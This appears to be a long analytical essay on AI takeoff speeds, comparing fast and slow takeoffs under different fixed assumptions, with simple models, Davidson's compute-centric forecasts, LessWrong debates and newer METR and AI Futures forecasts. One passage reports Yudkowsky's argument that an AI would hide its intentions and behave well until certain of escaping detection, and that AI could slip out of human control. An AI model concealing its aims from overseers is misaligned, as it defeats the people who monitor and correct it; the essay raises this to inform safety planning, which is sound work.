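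| When people lose control | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Slow is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| At superintelligence | 10 + 2k | 8 + 4k | k is above 1 |
| One year before superintelligence | 10 + k | 8 + 3k | k is above 1 |
| Halfway through takeoff | 10 + k | 8 + 2k | k is above 2 |
| As soon as takeoff starts | 10 | 8 | never |

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that k is greater than 1, meaning that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some time now to have more later. A k above 1 would justify a one-for-one exchange if people kept control until late in takeoff, but it might not if they lost control halfway.

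The value of k also affects how to divide safety research between preparing for slow takeoff and preparing for fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that if slow takeoff leaves much more time for safety work, people should try to bring one about, but research today should focus on preparing for a fast one. Less work would get done in the fast case, so each extra piece would probably make more difference. With T2 fixed, both cases have the same amount of time, but more work may still get done in the slow case. If k is 3 and people can prepare until superintelligence, the fast case contains the equivalent of 16 ordinary years of work and the slow case 20. With T1 fixed at year 10, the slow case would contain 22. The reason to focus on fast takeoff is therefore weaker when the comparison fixes T2, and it disappears if k is 1.

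### What people could do with the extra years

Much of the two years that a slow takeoff adds would come early, when AI systems are least dangerous. In the debate, Christiano mentioned AI progress accelerating through doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the whole series would take two years, like the fast takeoff in the example. Stretching it to four years makes the first three doubling times 24, 12 and 6 months. Of the 24 extra months, 12 come during the first doubling, 6 during the second and 3 during the third. Researchers would therefore have an extra year to study the weakest systems of the takeoff, but what they learned would have to apply to much stronger systems soon afterwards.

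Christiano expected the years of takeoff to give researchers time to try different approaches to safety and policymakers time to understand AI and respond. He also warned in *Takeoff speeds* that all this would happen within a few years, so people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

Yudkowsky was much more doubtful that people would use the time well. Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before incredibly powerful AI appeared. Yudkowsky compared this with Covid, which developed in fairly predictable waves. Governments reacted in their usual ways. Regulators worked slowly, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. On this view, four years of obvious change might add little useful policy beyond what two years would produce.

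He also thought that weaker systems could give false reassurance. An AI that could hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, and didn't want to be caught, would do nothing suspicious. Only a later system that was sure of hiding everything would act. An earlier system might also look well behaved because it had learned to avoid whatever its operators punished. Extra years with such systems could make people more confident without making them safer, in which case k might be below 1. This is a serious reason not to assume that k is high, but it applies mainly to what people learn from watching AI behave. They could still use the systems for research or examine their inner workings.

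Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, wrote that people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and put more effort into being able to steer government and company policy through a flood of new technologies. But that ability takes time to build, and with T2 fixed, the people who need it most have two fewer years before the flood begins.

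The LessWrong user Raemon, commenting on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, argued that Christiano's world "isn't actually rosier" than Yudkowsky's. In a slow takeoff, nobody can prepare one decisive action and assume the world will look the same when they are ready to carry it out. Raemon also thought that fairly dull machine-learning systems could get out of control and kill everyone before any AI began to improve itself. If that happened soon after takeoff started, people would have lost two years of preparation to the slow takeoff and gained almost nothing from it.

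## Holding fixed the research effort

If a slow takeoff and a fast one both end in year 12, the slow one's two extra years of transformative AI do nothing to bring superintelligence closer. That is a strange assumption about AI that changes AI research on a large scale, since researchers who get its help sooner should also finish sooner. A third comparison therefore holds fixed the amount of research needed to reach superintelligence and lets both dates move.

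The 2022 LessWrong post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues for comparing takeoffs in this way. Its author credits the point to Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano. In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes useful long before progress explodes, and companies use it to speed up their own AI research. Its success attracts money, talent and computing power, and as it takes over jobs elsewhere, more people are free to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI has little value until it crosses some threshold, so researchers have to reach it without AI's help, which probably takes longer. The post is about the time until AGI, or until whatever level of capability sets off explosive growth, but the same argument applies to superintelligence.

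Rob Kirk suggested picturing this as a graph with time along the bottom and the pace of AI research up the side. Pace multiplied by time is progress, so the area under the curve, up to the moment when AI crosses the threshold, is the total progress needed to get there. If both takeoffs need the same total, the areas must be equal, so the lower curve has to run for longer. The gradual curve reaches the threshold first in Kirk's picture, whereas Christiano's two curves met at the top on the same date.

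*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point by drawing a gradual curve and a sudden one on the same graph. The gradual curve is higher everywhere, so in a sense the "slow" takeoff is the faster of the two. In a footnote, the author wonders whether this only reflects where he drew the sudden jump. It would if the jump could be put at any date, since a jump in year 3 would beat almost any gradual curve. But if the jump is a discovery that takes a certain amount of research to reach, people will reach it sooner when AI has been helping them.

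### A simple model

Let E be the total research needed to reach superintelligence, counted in years of work at today's pace. Let g, the effort gap, be the part of E that remains once the first transformative AI exists. Until then, research runs at today's pace, so the first E − g years of work take exactly that many calendar years:

T1 = E − g

After T1, AI does part of the work and research runs m times as fast. The remaining g years of work then take g/m calendar years:

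D = g/m

T2 = E − g + g/m

Suppose that superintelligence requires 15 years of work at today's pace, and that research runs 2.5 times as fast after T1. An effort gap of five years gives the fast takeoff from the earlier comparisons, and a gap of ten years gives a takeoff twice as long:

Fast (g = 5): T1 = 15 − 5 = 10, D = 5/2.5 = 2, T2 = 12

Slow (g = 10): T1 = 15 − 10 = 5, D = 10/2.5 = 4, T2 = 9

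The slow takeoff starts five years earlier than the fast one and lasts twice as long, but ends three years earlier. The area under each curve is the same, 15 years of work at today's pace. The fast case has ten years at today's pace followed by two at 2.5 times that pace, while the slow case has five years at today's pace followed by four at the faster one. The slow case ends sooner because people have transformative AI's help with the middle third of the work, which then takes two years instead of five.

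Making the takeoff one year longer requires m more years of work between the first transformative AI and superintelligence. With total research effort fixed, that leaves m fewer years of work before the first transformative AI, so it arrives m years earlier. Superintelligence arrives only m − 1 years earlier because the takeoff lasts a year longer. If m is 2.5, each extra year of takeoff makes transformative AI arrive 2.5 years earlier and superintelligence 1.5 years earlier.

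The gap is zero if people do all 15 years of work by themselves, because superintelligence then appears in year 15 with no takeoff. If the first transformative AI arrives today, the 15 years of work takes six years. A takeoff that hasn't started yet can last six years at most, because its length can't exceed E/m.

If AI transformed the rest of the world but didn't speed up AI research, m would be 1 and superintelligence would arrive in year 15 whatever the size of the gap. The comparison with a fixed T2 is therefore a special case of this one.

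The model's crudest assumption is that m stays constant. AI at the start of a takeoff will help less than AI near the end, and a wider gap means starting with weaker AI. Suppose that in the slow case the first five years of work after T1 go only 1.5 times as fast as today, and the last five go 2.5 times as fast. The takeoff then lasts 3.3 + 2 = 5.3 years and ends in year 10.3. It is 3.3 years longer than the fast takeoff and ends 1.7 years earlier, so each extra year of takeoff now brings superintelligence forward by only half a year. The slow takeoff would still end first as long as even its weakest AI sped up research a little.

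### Davidson's exchange rate

Davidson found the same trade-off in a much larger model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measures the difficulty of building AGI by the computation needed to train it with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, and he thinks 20%-AI would need about a ten-thousandth of that, or 10³². If the gap were a factor of a million instead, 20%-AI would need only 10³⁰. AGI would be as hard to build as before, but 20%-AI would need a hundredth of the computation, so it would arrive and start to speed up research sooner, and AGI would follow sooner.

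When Davidson varied the takeoff in this way while keeping AGI equally hard to build, shortening takeoff by two years delayed 100%-AI by three years. In the simple model, the same change delays superintelligence by 2(m − 1) years, which is three years if m is 2.5. Another of his results suggests about the same speed-up. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI automates none of the work and about five if it does, which he describes as a roughly 2.5-fold reduction.

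The agreement is only suggestive, partly because Davidson's model also lets spending grow. Once AI can readily do 6% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, investors "wake up" to its potential. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips then triples every year until it reaches a ceiling, and the people and equipment devoted to hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%. A wider gap also brings the 6% mark forward, so some of the three years in his exchange rate comes from earlier spending rather than AI's own work. AI's help also builds up gradually in his model, starting before 20%-AI, whereas in the simple model it begins all at once.

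Comparing Davidson's model with Bio Anchors, Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines without these feedback loops, gives a rough idea of the proportions. Davidson estimates that AGI arrives about six years earlier in his model because of help from AI systems short of AGI, and about two years earlier because the share of world output spent on training grows faster. But the six years include the effect of a richer economy buying more chips, so these figures don't separate the effects of labour and money.

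In Davidson's model, research goes 2.5 times as fast once AI has taken over somewhere between 26% and 60% of the tasks. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). That alone gives a speed-up of 2.5 when x is 60%. Output rises further if a huge number of AIs work on the automated tasks, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Davidson's best guess is that the total multiplier is at most the cube of 1/(1 − x), which reaches 2.5 when x is about 26%. These are immediate gains, and they would shrink as researchers used up the easier discoveries.

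In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report found it counterintuitive that a smaller gap goes with later AGI, and advised him to point this out every time it came up. Settings that Davidson labelled "aggressive" because they made takeoff faster could be "conservative" about when AGI would arrive. The reviewer also suspected that the gap was wider than Davidson thought, because jobs vary so much in how hard they are for AI. If the gap is wider and AGI is as hard to build as Davidson assumed, takeoff will be slower and AGI will arrive sooner than he predicted.

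The trade-off also made a late arrival of AGI seem less likely. Even if AGI is extremely hard to build, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy or noticeably speeds up research might be much easier, and either could soon lead to AGI. Davidson concluded that AGI would probably arrive by 2060 unless it is very hard to build and the gap in difficulty between it and this earlier AI is narrow.

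In the same forecasts, early AGI tends to go with a fast takeoff. This is consistent with the earlier points, because the tendency appears when the difficulty of AGI varies. If superintelligence needed only eight years of work, three of them after T1, takeoff would start in year 5, last 1.2 years and end in year 6.2. It would be faster and earlier than the slow takeoff above because superintelligence would need less work in total.

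When less work remains, there is also less room to trade an earlier start for a longer takeoff. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later reworking of Davidson's model, moves the estimated date of full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. If only five years of work remained and m were still 2.5, a takeoff that had not yet begun could last at most two years. Anyone who expected a longer one would have to think that it had already started, that research would speed up less, or that more work remained.

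### What "all else being equal" leaves open

The 2022 post was originally titled "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines". One commenter called this very misleading, because one person can coherently expect a sudden takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. The author agreed and added the words about difficulty to the title.

The commenter also disliked the post's phrase "all else being equal". Any sudden scenario differs from any gradual one in many ways, so someone has to decide what counts as "else". We could hold fixed the total research effort, the total human research effort, or the criteria people use to allocate resources. The commenter doubted that there was an intuitive answer. The choice matters a great deal when the comparison is worked through with numbers.

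The simple model holds total research effort fixed, whether people or machines supply it. Suppose instead that only human effort is held fixed, at the 12 years people work in the fast case. If the number of researchers never changes, that work also takes 12 calendar years in the slow case, so superintelligence arrives in year 12 and a four-year takeoff has to start in year 8. Fixing human effort is then the same as fixing T2, the date superintelligence arrives.

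But this comparison implies that superintelligence was harder to reach in the slow case. AI now helps for four years instead of two, so the total work done is 8 + 4 × 2.5 = 18 years, against 15 in the fast case. The extra difficulty must exactly equal the work that the extra AI help supplied. A slow takeoff might well go with a harder problem, but there is no obvious reason for the two amounts to match.

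If the number of researchers grows, holding human effort fixed no longer fixes T2. If AI frees enough people from other jobs to double the research staff during takeoff, the fast case uses 10 + 2 × 2 = 14 years of human effort, measured by today's staff. In the slow case, four years of takeoff supply eight of those 14 years, so takeoff has to begin in year 6 and ends in year 10.

By the end of a takeoff, total research effort could be far greater than human effort. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* quotes Davidson's rough calculation of the work needed to double the quality of AI software. If 20,000 good researchers can do it in two years, it takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposes that a doubling will be a hundred times harder by the time AGI exists, so it would take four million researcher-years, or 200 years for the same 20,000 people. But on his assumptions there would also be enough computing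 power to run 100 million AGIs as researchers, and the first doubling would take about a month. A comparison that held human effort fixed would leave out nearly all of that work.

The commenter's last option was to fix the criteria for allocating resources. Suppose investors always respond to transformative AI by spending enough to double the pace of research again, so that m is 5. The fast takeoff has five years of work left at T1 and ends in year 11, while the slow one has ten years left and ends in year 7. The slow takeoff finishes four years ahead instead of three because the spending starts earlier. If the comparison instead fixed the amount investors spend in each calendar year, that extra year would disappear, and the slow takeoff's lead would come only from the help of AI itself.

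### Two assumptions with opposite results

Another commenter agreed that early AI would speed up research, but said that holding the difficulty of AGI fixed was not enough to show which takeoff would end first. The commenter gave two examples with different starting assumptions. Both are easier to follow with year 12 as the common date.

In one commenter's example, AGI would arrive in year 12 under both gradual and fast takeoff if AI gave no help with research. But AI half as difficult to build as AGI comes earlier under gradual takeoff. That AI speeds up research, so AGI arrives in year 6, sooner than under fast takeoff.

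In the other example, AI half as difficult as AGI would arrive in year 12 in both cases. AGI arrives that same year in the sudden case, but would take until year 18 in the gradual case. Once we allow for the help that even weaker systems give, the half-difficult AI arrives in year 6 in the gradual case and AGI in year 15, three years later than in the sudden case.

These are the comparisons with a fixed T2 and a fixed T1, with AI's effect on research added afterwards. They give opposite results because "difficulty" has two meanings. In the second example, reaching AGI without help from AI takes 18 years of work in the gradual case and 12 in the sudden one. AGI is equally difficult in both cases only in the sense that it is the same level of capability. If difficulty means the amount of research required, the example does not hold it fixed.

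The commenter is right that the claim in the 2022 post's title doesn't follow from its wording alone. It follows if "difficulty" means research effort, as the area-under-the-curve picture requires. Someone who holds fixed only the capabilities of AGI, and has no view about how much work separates it from weaker AI, can't draw the conclusion.

### AGI tomorrow

Stefan Schubert proposed a counterexample in the comments. If a sudden takeoff gives us AGI tomorrow, a gradual takeoff could not be over by then, so in this case a more gradual takeoff doesn't imply that AGI arrives sooner.

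A commenter called Rohin replied that the difficulty of building AGI differs between Schubert's two scenarios. If AGI arrives tomorrow, people already know enough to build it. If takeoff is going to be gradual, they don't, which is partly why it will be gradual. The post's author agreed, and suggested that people who expect a sudden takeoff soon think explosive growth requires only a low level of capability, which AI will reach before it is useful enough to spread through the economy.

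Rohin's reply is correct but incomplete. In the simple model, a future takeoff can last no longer than E/m. If only a day's work remains before superintelligence, a takeoff lasting several years is impossible at that level of difficulty, so we have no gradual takeoff to compare with the sudden one. The commenter who gave the two examples also noticed this. Schubert's case refutes the claim if we treat an impossible gradual takeoff as one with a very long timeline. Otherwise, the comparison has no answer.

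The author used this convention in the opposite case. If every small improvement in AI is hard, a sudden takeoff can't happen, and the author argued that a gradual one still arrives earlier, "sooner than never". By the same reasoning, a sudden takeoff tomorrow arrives sooner than a gradual one that can't happen, so the author can't count the first case and dismiss the second. The claim holds only for levels of difficulty at which both kinds of takeoff are possible. That range is narrower than "every choice of AGI difficulty", but it still covers the cases that most forecasters argue about.

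### Whether early AI speeds up research

One participant thought the word "gradual" was causing the confusion and suggested saying more plainly that, for any given difficulty, faster growth before takeoff means a shorter timeline. This is obviously true. Someone replied that the original claim had sounded deeper than it was because it blurred a trivial meaning with a more interesting one that might be false.

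That is a fair comment on the arithmetic, since covering the same distance at a higher speed takes less time. The substantial claim is that AI well short of superintelligence speeds up AI research enough to matter. This was mostly a prediction when the post appeared in 2022. The strongest evidence for it now is the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If AI's share of that acceleration corresponds to a speed-up of 1.8, each extra year of takeoff would bring superintelligence forward by 0.8 years. If the overall acceleration is only 1.1, the bottom of its range, each extra year would bring superintelligence forward by at most 0.1 years.

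Another objection in the comments was that a gradual takeoff won't shorten the timeline if investment in the sudden case is already saturated, so that more resources wouldn't help. If this applied to AI labour as well as money, m would be 1 and both takeoffs in the example would end in year 15. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how something close to this could happen. The first few thousand AI researchers might do all the work that doesn't depend on a long training run or a new chip factory, and the millions of others would then sit idle until the runs and factories were finished.

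This kind of saturation is a matter of degree. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AGIs could speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold without any additional equipment. METR's observations at Anthropic also count against complete saturation, because faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration there. The objection would hold if companies kept adding AI labour and this no longer sped up research, because a slow takeoff would then no longer bring superintelligence forward.

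Someone else questioned whether early AI would bring in as much money during a gradual takeoff as the post assumes. Companies need time to turn a research model into a product, and their customers need time to work out how to use it. If progress is quick, a company such as DeepMind may not bother to sell its current models, because it will soon have better ones. Selling them makes more sense before a sudden takeoff, when each model stays close to the state of the art for longer. This objection weakens the argument about funding but not the one about AI's direct effect on research, since a company's own researchers can use a model that it never sells.

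They might still need time to learn to use it well. Suppose that AI gives no help for a full year after T1, so that researchers do one year of work at the old pace and the rest 2.5 times as fast:

Fast: D = 1 + 4/2.5 = 2.6, T2 = 12.6

Slow: D = 1 + 9/2.5 = 4.6, T2 = 9.6

Both takeoffs end about seven months later than before, and the slow one still ends three years earlier than the fast one. A delay would reduce the difference only if it were longer in the slow case, perhaps because weaker AI is harder to use. Davidson expects the delays in AI research to be fairly short, since researchers don't need a regulator's approval or customers' trust to use their tools.

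### The three comparisons side by side

In each comparison, the fast takeoff runs from year 10 to year 12 and the slow one lasts four years. The table gives the dates of the slow takeoff, the changes in preparation time relative to the fast one, and a threshold. The slow takeoff leaves people better prepared only if a year of preparation during takeoff is worth more than that number of years before takeoff. The figures are based on the assumption that people can keep preparing until superintelligence arrives.

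| What stays fixed | Slow takeoff | Years before takeoff | Years during takeoff | Total years | Break-even value of a takeoff year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the first transformative AI (T1) | year 10 to year 14 | no change | +2 | +2 | none needed |
| Date of superintelligence (T2) | year 8 to year 12 | −2 | +2 | no change | 1 |
| Research effort (E) | year 5 to year 9 | −5 | +2 | −3 | m, here 2.5 |

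A slow takeoff always adds two years during takeoff, but the number of earlier years lost ranges from zero to five. With the research effort fixed, people lose m earlier years for each year they gain during takeoff. If a takeoff year is worth k earlier years, total preparation is 10 + 2k in the fast case and 5 + 4k in the slow case. The two are equal when k is 2.5.

The break-even value equals the research speed-up because both cases take the same amount of research to reach superintelligence. If AI speeds up safety research exactly as much as it speeds up the research that leads to superintelligence, a year during takeoff produces 2.5 years' worth of safety work. By the time superintelligence arrives, safety researchers have done the equivalent of 10 + 5 = 15 years of work in the fast case and 5 + 10 = 15 in the slow one. The slow takeoff gives them no advantage unless a takeoff year has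 some extra value, for instance because they can experiment on more realistic systems, or unless AI speeds up safety research more than the research that leads to superintelligence.

A slow takeoff is worse for preparation that AI can't speed up. If passing laws and training inspectors take as long during takeoff as before it, k is 1 for that work and the slow takeoff leaves three fewer years for it. A ten-year programme to train AI inspectors would be only half finished when the slow takeoff began, and superintelligence would arrive a year before the programme ended. A slow takeoff also compares less favourably if people lose control before takeoff ends. If they lose it halfway through, preparation comes to 10 + k in the fast case and 5 + 2k in the slow one, so a takeoff year would have to be worth more than five ordinary ones for the slow case to allow more preparation.

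## Why the cause of a slow takeoff decides which date moves

Each comparison so far began with a choice of what to hold fixed. In reality, nobody can make that choice, because the cause of a slow takeoff determines whether the first transformative AI arrives earlier, superintelligence arrives later, or both dates move.

In the effort model, takeoff lasts g/m years, where g is the effort gap (the work that remains after T1) and m is how much AI speeds that work up. Takeoff can be slow because g is large or because m is small. The gap can be large because useful AI is easier to build than people thought, or because superintelligence is harder. The table lists five changes to the fast takeoff, each of which stretches it from two years to four.

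| Cause | Total effort (E) | Effort gap (g) | Speed-up (m) | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the fast takeoff) | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | year 10 | year 12 |
| AI becomes useful at a lower capability level | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | year 5 | year 9 |
| Useful AI is easier and superintelligence harder | 18 | 10 | 2.5 | year 8 | year 12 |
| AI speeds up research less | 15 | 5 | 1.25 | year 10 | year 14 |
| Superintelligence is harder, useful AI is not | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | year 10 | year 14 |
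| Every step is twice as hard | 30 | 10 | 2.5 | year 20 | year 24 |

The slow takeoffs are all equally long, yet superintelligence arrives as early as year 9 or as late as year 24.

### A wide gap can open at either end

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) gives a historical reason to think that useful AI might come at a fairly low level of capability. Davidson suggests that people have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, by methods that were far from able to automate the rest. AI might automate a fifth of today's tasks in the same way, by relying on its huge memory, its ability to work without sleep, or the ease of checking its answers. Both dates then move earlier, as they did when research effort was fixed.

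The same reasoning works in reverse if partial automation is hard. The tasks in a job are tangled together, and companies usually need decades to reorganise work around a machine that does only part of it. Without that time, an AI that could take over a fifth of a job might have to be nearly as capable as one that could do the whole job. Suppose this cuts the gap to 2.5 years of work:

T1 = 15 − 2.5 = 12.5, D = 2.5/2.5 = 1, T2 = 13.5

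Takeoff is now only half as long as in the fast case, and superintelligence arrives a year and a half later.

The gap could also widen because the last stretch of research is harder. An AI in training may need to think for only a few seconds per example on some tasks, but work for weeks on others before it gets feedback. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates that if short examples were enough for 20%-AI but AGI needed long ones, AGI would require more than 100,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI. Someone who had already dated 20%-AI correctly and then learned that AGI needed the long examples should keep T1 the same and move T2 later.

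Much of the evidence for a wide gap doesn't show which end has moved. In 2023, Davidson noted that language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about a ten-thousandth of the computation that others would need. This suggests that tasks vary widely in how hard they are for AI. But it doesn't show whether the easy tasks are easier than people thought, which would bring superintelligence forward to year 9 in the example, or the hard tasks are harder, which would delay it to year 14.

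If tasks simply vary more than expected, the start may require less work and the end more, which would move T2 in opposite directions. Each year of work taken off the start brings superintelligence forward by 0.6 years, because that year of work now falls after T1 and takes 0.4 years instead of one. Each year of work added at the end delays superintelligence by 0.4 years. T2 therefore stays at 12 only if the work added at the end is one and a half times the work taken off the start, as in the table, where useful AI takes two years less work and superintelligence takes three years more. A cause that moves both ends is plausible, but there is no reason to expect that ratio.

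### Weak help from AI

Takeoff could also be slow because AI adds less to research than people hoped. Davidson lists several possible reasons: new researchers may need years before they can contribute at the cutting edge, people duplicate each other's work, and the tasks AI still can't do delay the rest. Companies or governments might also slow research deliberately, as the US and Chinese governments do in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

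In the table, weak help leaves T1 at year 10, but only because the effort model has AI's help begin at T1. Real AI systems help earlier. Suppose that, where AI is good at research, the last five years of work before T1 go 1.25 times as fast as today and everything after T1 goes 2.5 times as fast. Where it is poor at research, it gives no help before T1 and a speed-up of 1.25 afterwards:

Strong help: T1 = 5 + 5/1.25 = 9, D = 2, T2 = 11

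Weak help: T1 = 10, D = 4, T2 = 14

Weak help now delays the start by a year as well as doubling the length of takeoff. This is one way a slow takeoff can come with a late start.

Weak help and a harder last stretch produce the same dates in the table, but they don't leave people equally well prepared. If AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, four years of takeoff produce 10 years' worth of safety work when m is 2.5 but only five when m is 1.25, the same as the two-year fast takeoff. So when weak help is the cause, the two extra years add time for passing laws and training people, but no additional safety research.

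### When the start has already passed

A wide gap can make the first milestone earlier only if that milestone is still in the future. In Kwa's forecasting model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the milestone has already passed. He assumes that AI could already automate between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, which would put AI past Davidson's 20% mark.

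Automation in Kwa's model follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve is more stretched if effective compute must grow more to take AI from automating half of the tasks to 73%. The required growth is uncertain, and his range runs from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. More required growth means a wider gap between partial and nearly full automation. Since today's level of automation fixes the start of the curve, all the extra growth must happen in the future, which delays the end. The median forecast for 99% automation is 2032, or 2036 if the required growth is more than about 37-fold.

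Davidson and Kwa draw opposite conclusions from a wide difficulty gap because they hold different things fixed. Davidson fixed the difficulty of AGI, so widening the gap made 20%-AI easier and brought both dates forward. Kwa fixed what AI can do today, so widening the gap makes the end of takeoff harder to reach. Anyone who thinks takeoff in AI research began in 2026 should reason like Kwa, at least about that milestone.

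### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Nobody knows how much research superintelligence requires, so a forecaster has to consider several levels of difficulty. The next table has two worlds in which superintelligence is easy and two in which it is hard, all with a speed-up of 2.5.

| World | Total effort (E) | Effort gap (g) | T1 | D | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, narrow gap | 9 | 2.5 | year 6.5 | 1 year | year 7.5 |
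| Easy, wide gap | 9 | 5 | year 4 | 2 years | year 6 |
| Hard, narrow gap | 24 | 10 | year 14 | 4 years | year 18 |
| Hard, wide gap | 24 | 15 | year 9 | 6 years | year 15 |

A slower takeoff brings superintelligence a year and a half earlier in the easy worlds and three years earlier in the hard ones. But both hard worlds have slower takeoffs than both easy ones, and superintelligence arrives much later in them. Across all four worlds, an extra year of takeoff is therefore associated with superintelligence arriving about two years later. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

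Because of this reversal, news of a slower takeoff can correctly move one forecaster's date later and another's earlier. Suppose the four worlds are equally likely. A forecaster who doesn't know which one she is in expects superintelligence in year 11.6 on average. If she learns that takeoff will last at least four years, she can rule out the easy worlds, and her average moves to year 16.5. A second forecaster already knows that superintelligence is hard, so he starts at year 16.5. If he learns that takeoff will last six years rather than four, he moves his date earlier, to year 15.

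Neither forecaster has learned what would happen if somebody deliberately slowed takeoff. For the first forecaster, a slow takeoff is evidence that superintelligence was difficult all along, and slowing an easy takeoff wouldn't make superintelligence difficult in the same way.

The pattern across worlds depends on hard worlds having wider gaps. If the gap were five years of work everywhere, takeoff would last two years whether superintelligence arrived in year 6 or year 21, and you couldn't infer the date from its length. The gap can't be larger than the whole task, which is some reason to expect wider gaps in hard worlds. But a very hard problem could still have a narrow gap if useful AI were nearly as hard to build as superintelligence.

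### Davidson's forecasts at two levels of difficulty

Davidson's 2023 forecasts show this pattern. They are dated, since he made them when he thought AI couldn't readily automate even 1% of economic tasks, but he worked out the effect of difficulty more explicitly than most later forecasters. He gave a 25% chance that the step from 20%-AI to 100%-AI would take less than a year, assuming a median of 10³⁶ operations to train AGI. He says this chance would have been about 40% if his median had been 10³¹, a hundred-thousandth as much. The chance of less than three years would have risen from 50% to 70%, and of less than ten years from 80% to 90%.

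Davidson adjusted these probabilities by eye from his model's output. Both dates move in the output itself. He ran 10,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. With the higher requirements, the median date for full automation of cognitive tasks was 2043 and the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. With the lower requirements, the medians were late 2033 and 1.7 years. AGI came almost ten years earlier, and takeoff was about 40% shorter.

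The difference is much smaller when he measures takeoff by tasks in AI research. The median falls only from 4.3 years with the higher requirements to 3.7 with the lower ones. The fastest takeoffs don't get shorter, since the fastest tenth take less than 1.6 years with the higher requirements and less than 1.7 with the lower ones. So the link between early AGI and fast takeoff depends partly on which tasks he uses to measure takeoff.

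Part of the link between early AGI and fast takeoff follows from the limit on the gap. Davidson discarded any combination of inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many cases in which AGI was easy and the gap was wide, and lowered the median gap from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about 2,000. He also built in two correlations, so that when AGI requires more computation, the gap tends to be wider and investment growth slower. He had reasons for both, for instance that a cheaper AGI would let spending grow quickly from a low base. But because he built these correlations in, the simulations aren't independent evidence for the link, and he thought he had probably made the correlations too strong.

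In his best-guess scenarios, too, a wide gap offsets some of the delay from greater difficulty. The table compares his model with Bio Anchors, which doesn't include any help from AI.

| Operations needed to train AGI | Gap from 20%-AI to AGI | Bio Anchors | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | a factor of 1,000 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | a factor of 10,000 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | a factor of 1,000,000 | 2062 | 2050 |

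Making AGI a million times harder to train delays it by 19 years in Bio Anchors and by 12 in Davidson's model. Davidson says that how much sooner AGI arrives in his model is very sensitive to the wider gap, though the models also differ in other ways. Greater difficulty still delays AGI on net, so the hardest scenario has the latest date.

If takeoff is very slow, AGI almost has to arrive late. Davidson found it hard to make his model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ operations. AI progress was already fast in 2023 and would probably be faster after 20%-AI. If ten years of such progress weren't enough to reach AGI, AGI would have to be far harder to build than 20%-AI, which he already thought was a long way off.

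### How the AI Futures Model works

A newer model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), follows AI research at a leading company through three stages rather than starting from the computation needed for AGI.

In the first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, AI learns to do all of the company's coding. The forecasters extend METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and guess what length would correspond to full automation. They also allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of task length is easier than the one before.

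In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with an AI that makes all human researchers obsolete. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but the company soon runs short of computing power to run them. The stage is shorter if AI already has fairly good taste when it masters coding, and if its taste improves quickly.

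In the third stage, AI improves itself without humans until it reaches superintelligence. The model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If T1 is the date of the Automated Coder and T2 is the date of superintelligence, the first stage determines when takeoff starts and the other two determine how long it lasts.

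The length depends heavily on a race between two rates. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas also become harder to find as software improves. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the value of the company's experiments by 2^q, through better taste, and makes the next improvement harder by a factor of 2^h. The pace of software progress then changes by a factor of 2^(q − h). Taste itself doubles once for every 1/q doublings of efficiency, so each doubling of taste takes b times as long as the last, where

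b = 2^(h/q − 1)

If computing power stays the same and coding gets no better, each doubling takes b times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up when b is below 1 and slow down when it is above 1. In the median case, h is 0.315 and q is 0.248, which makes b about 1.2, and five doublings take 7.4 times as long as the first one. With b at 0.7, they would take only 2.8 times as long.

A value of 0.7 is roughly the median in the forecasters' previous model, which they built for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. Reaching 0.7 from the new model's median case would require taste to improve about 2.6 times as fast, with ideas still getting harder to find at the same rate. In the new model, 38% of simulations have b below 1, and 17% have feedback at least as strong as the previous model's median.

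### Early coders and strong feedback

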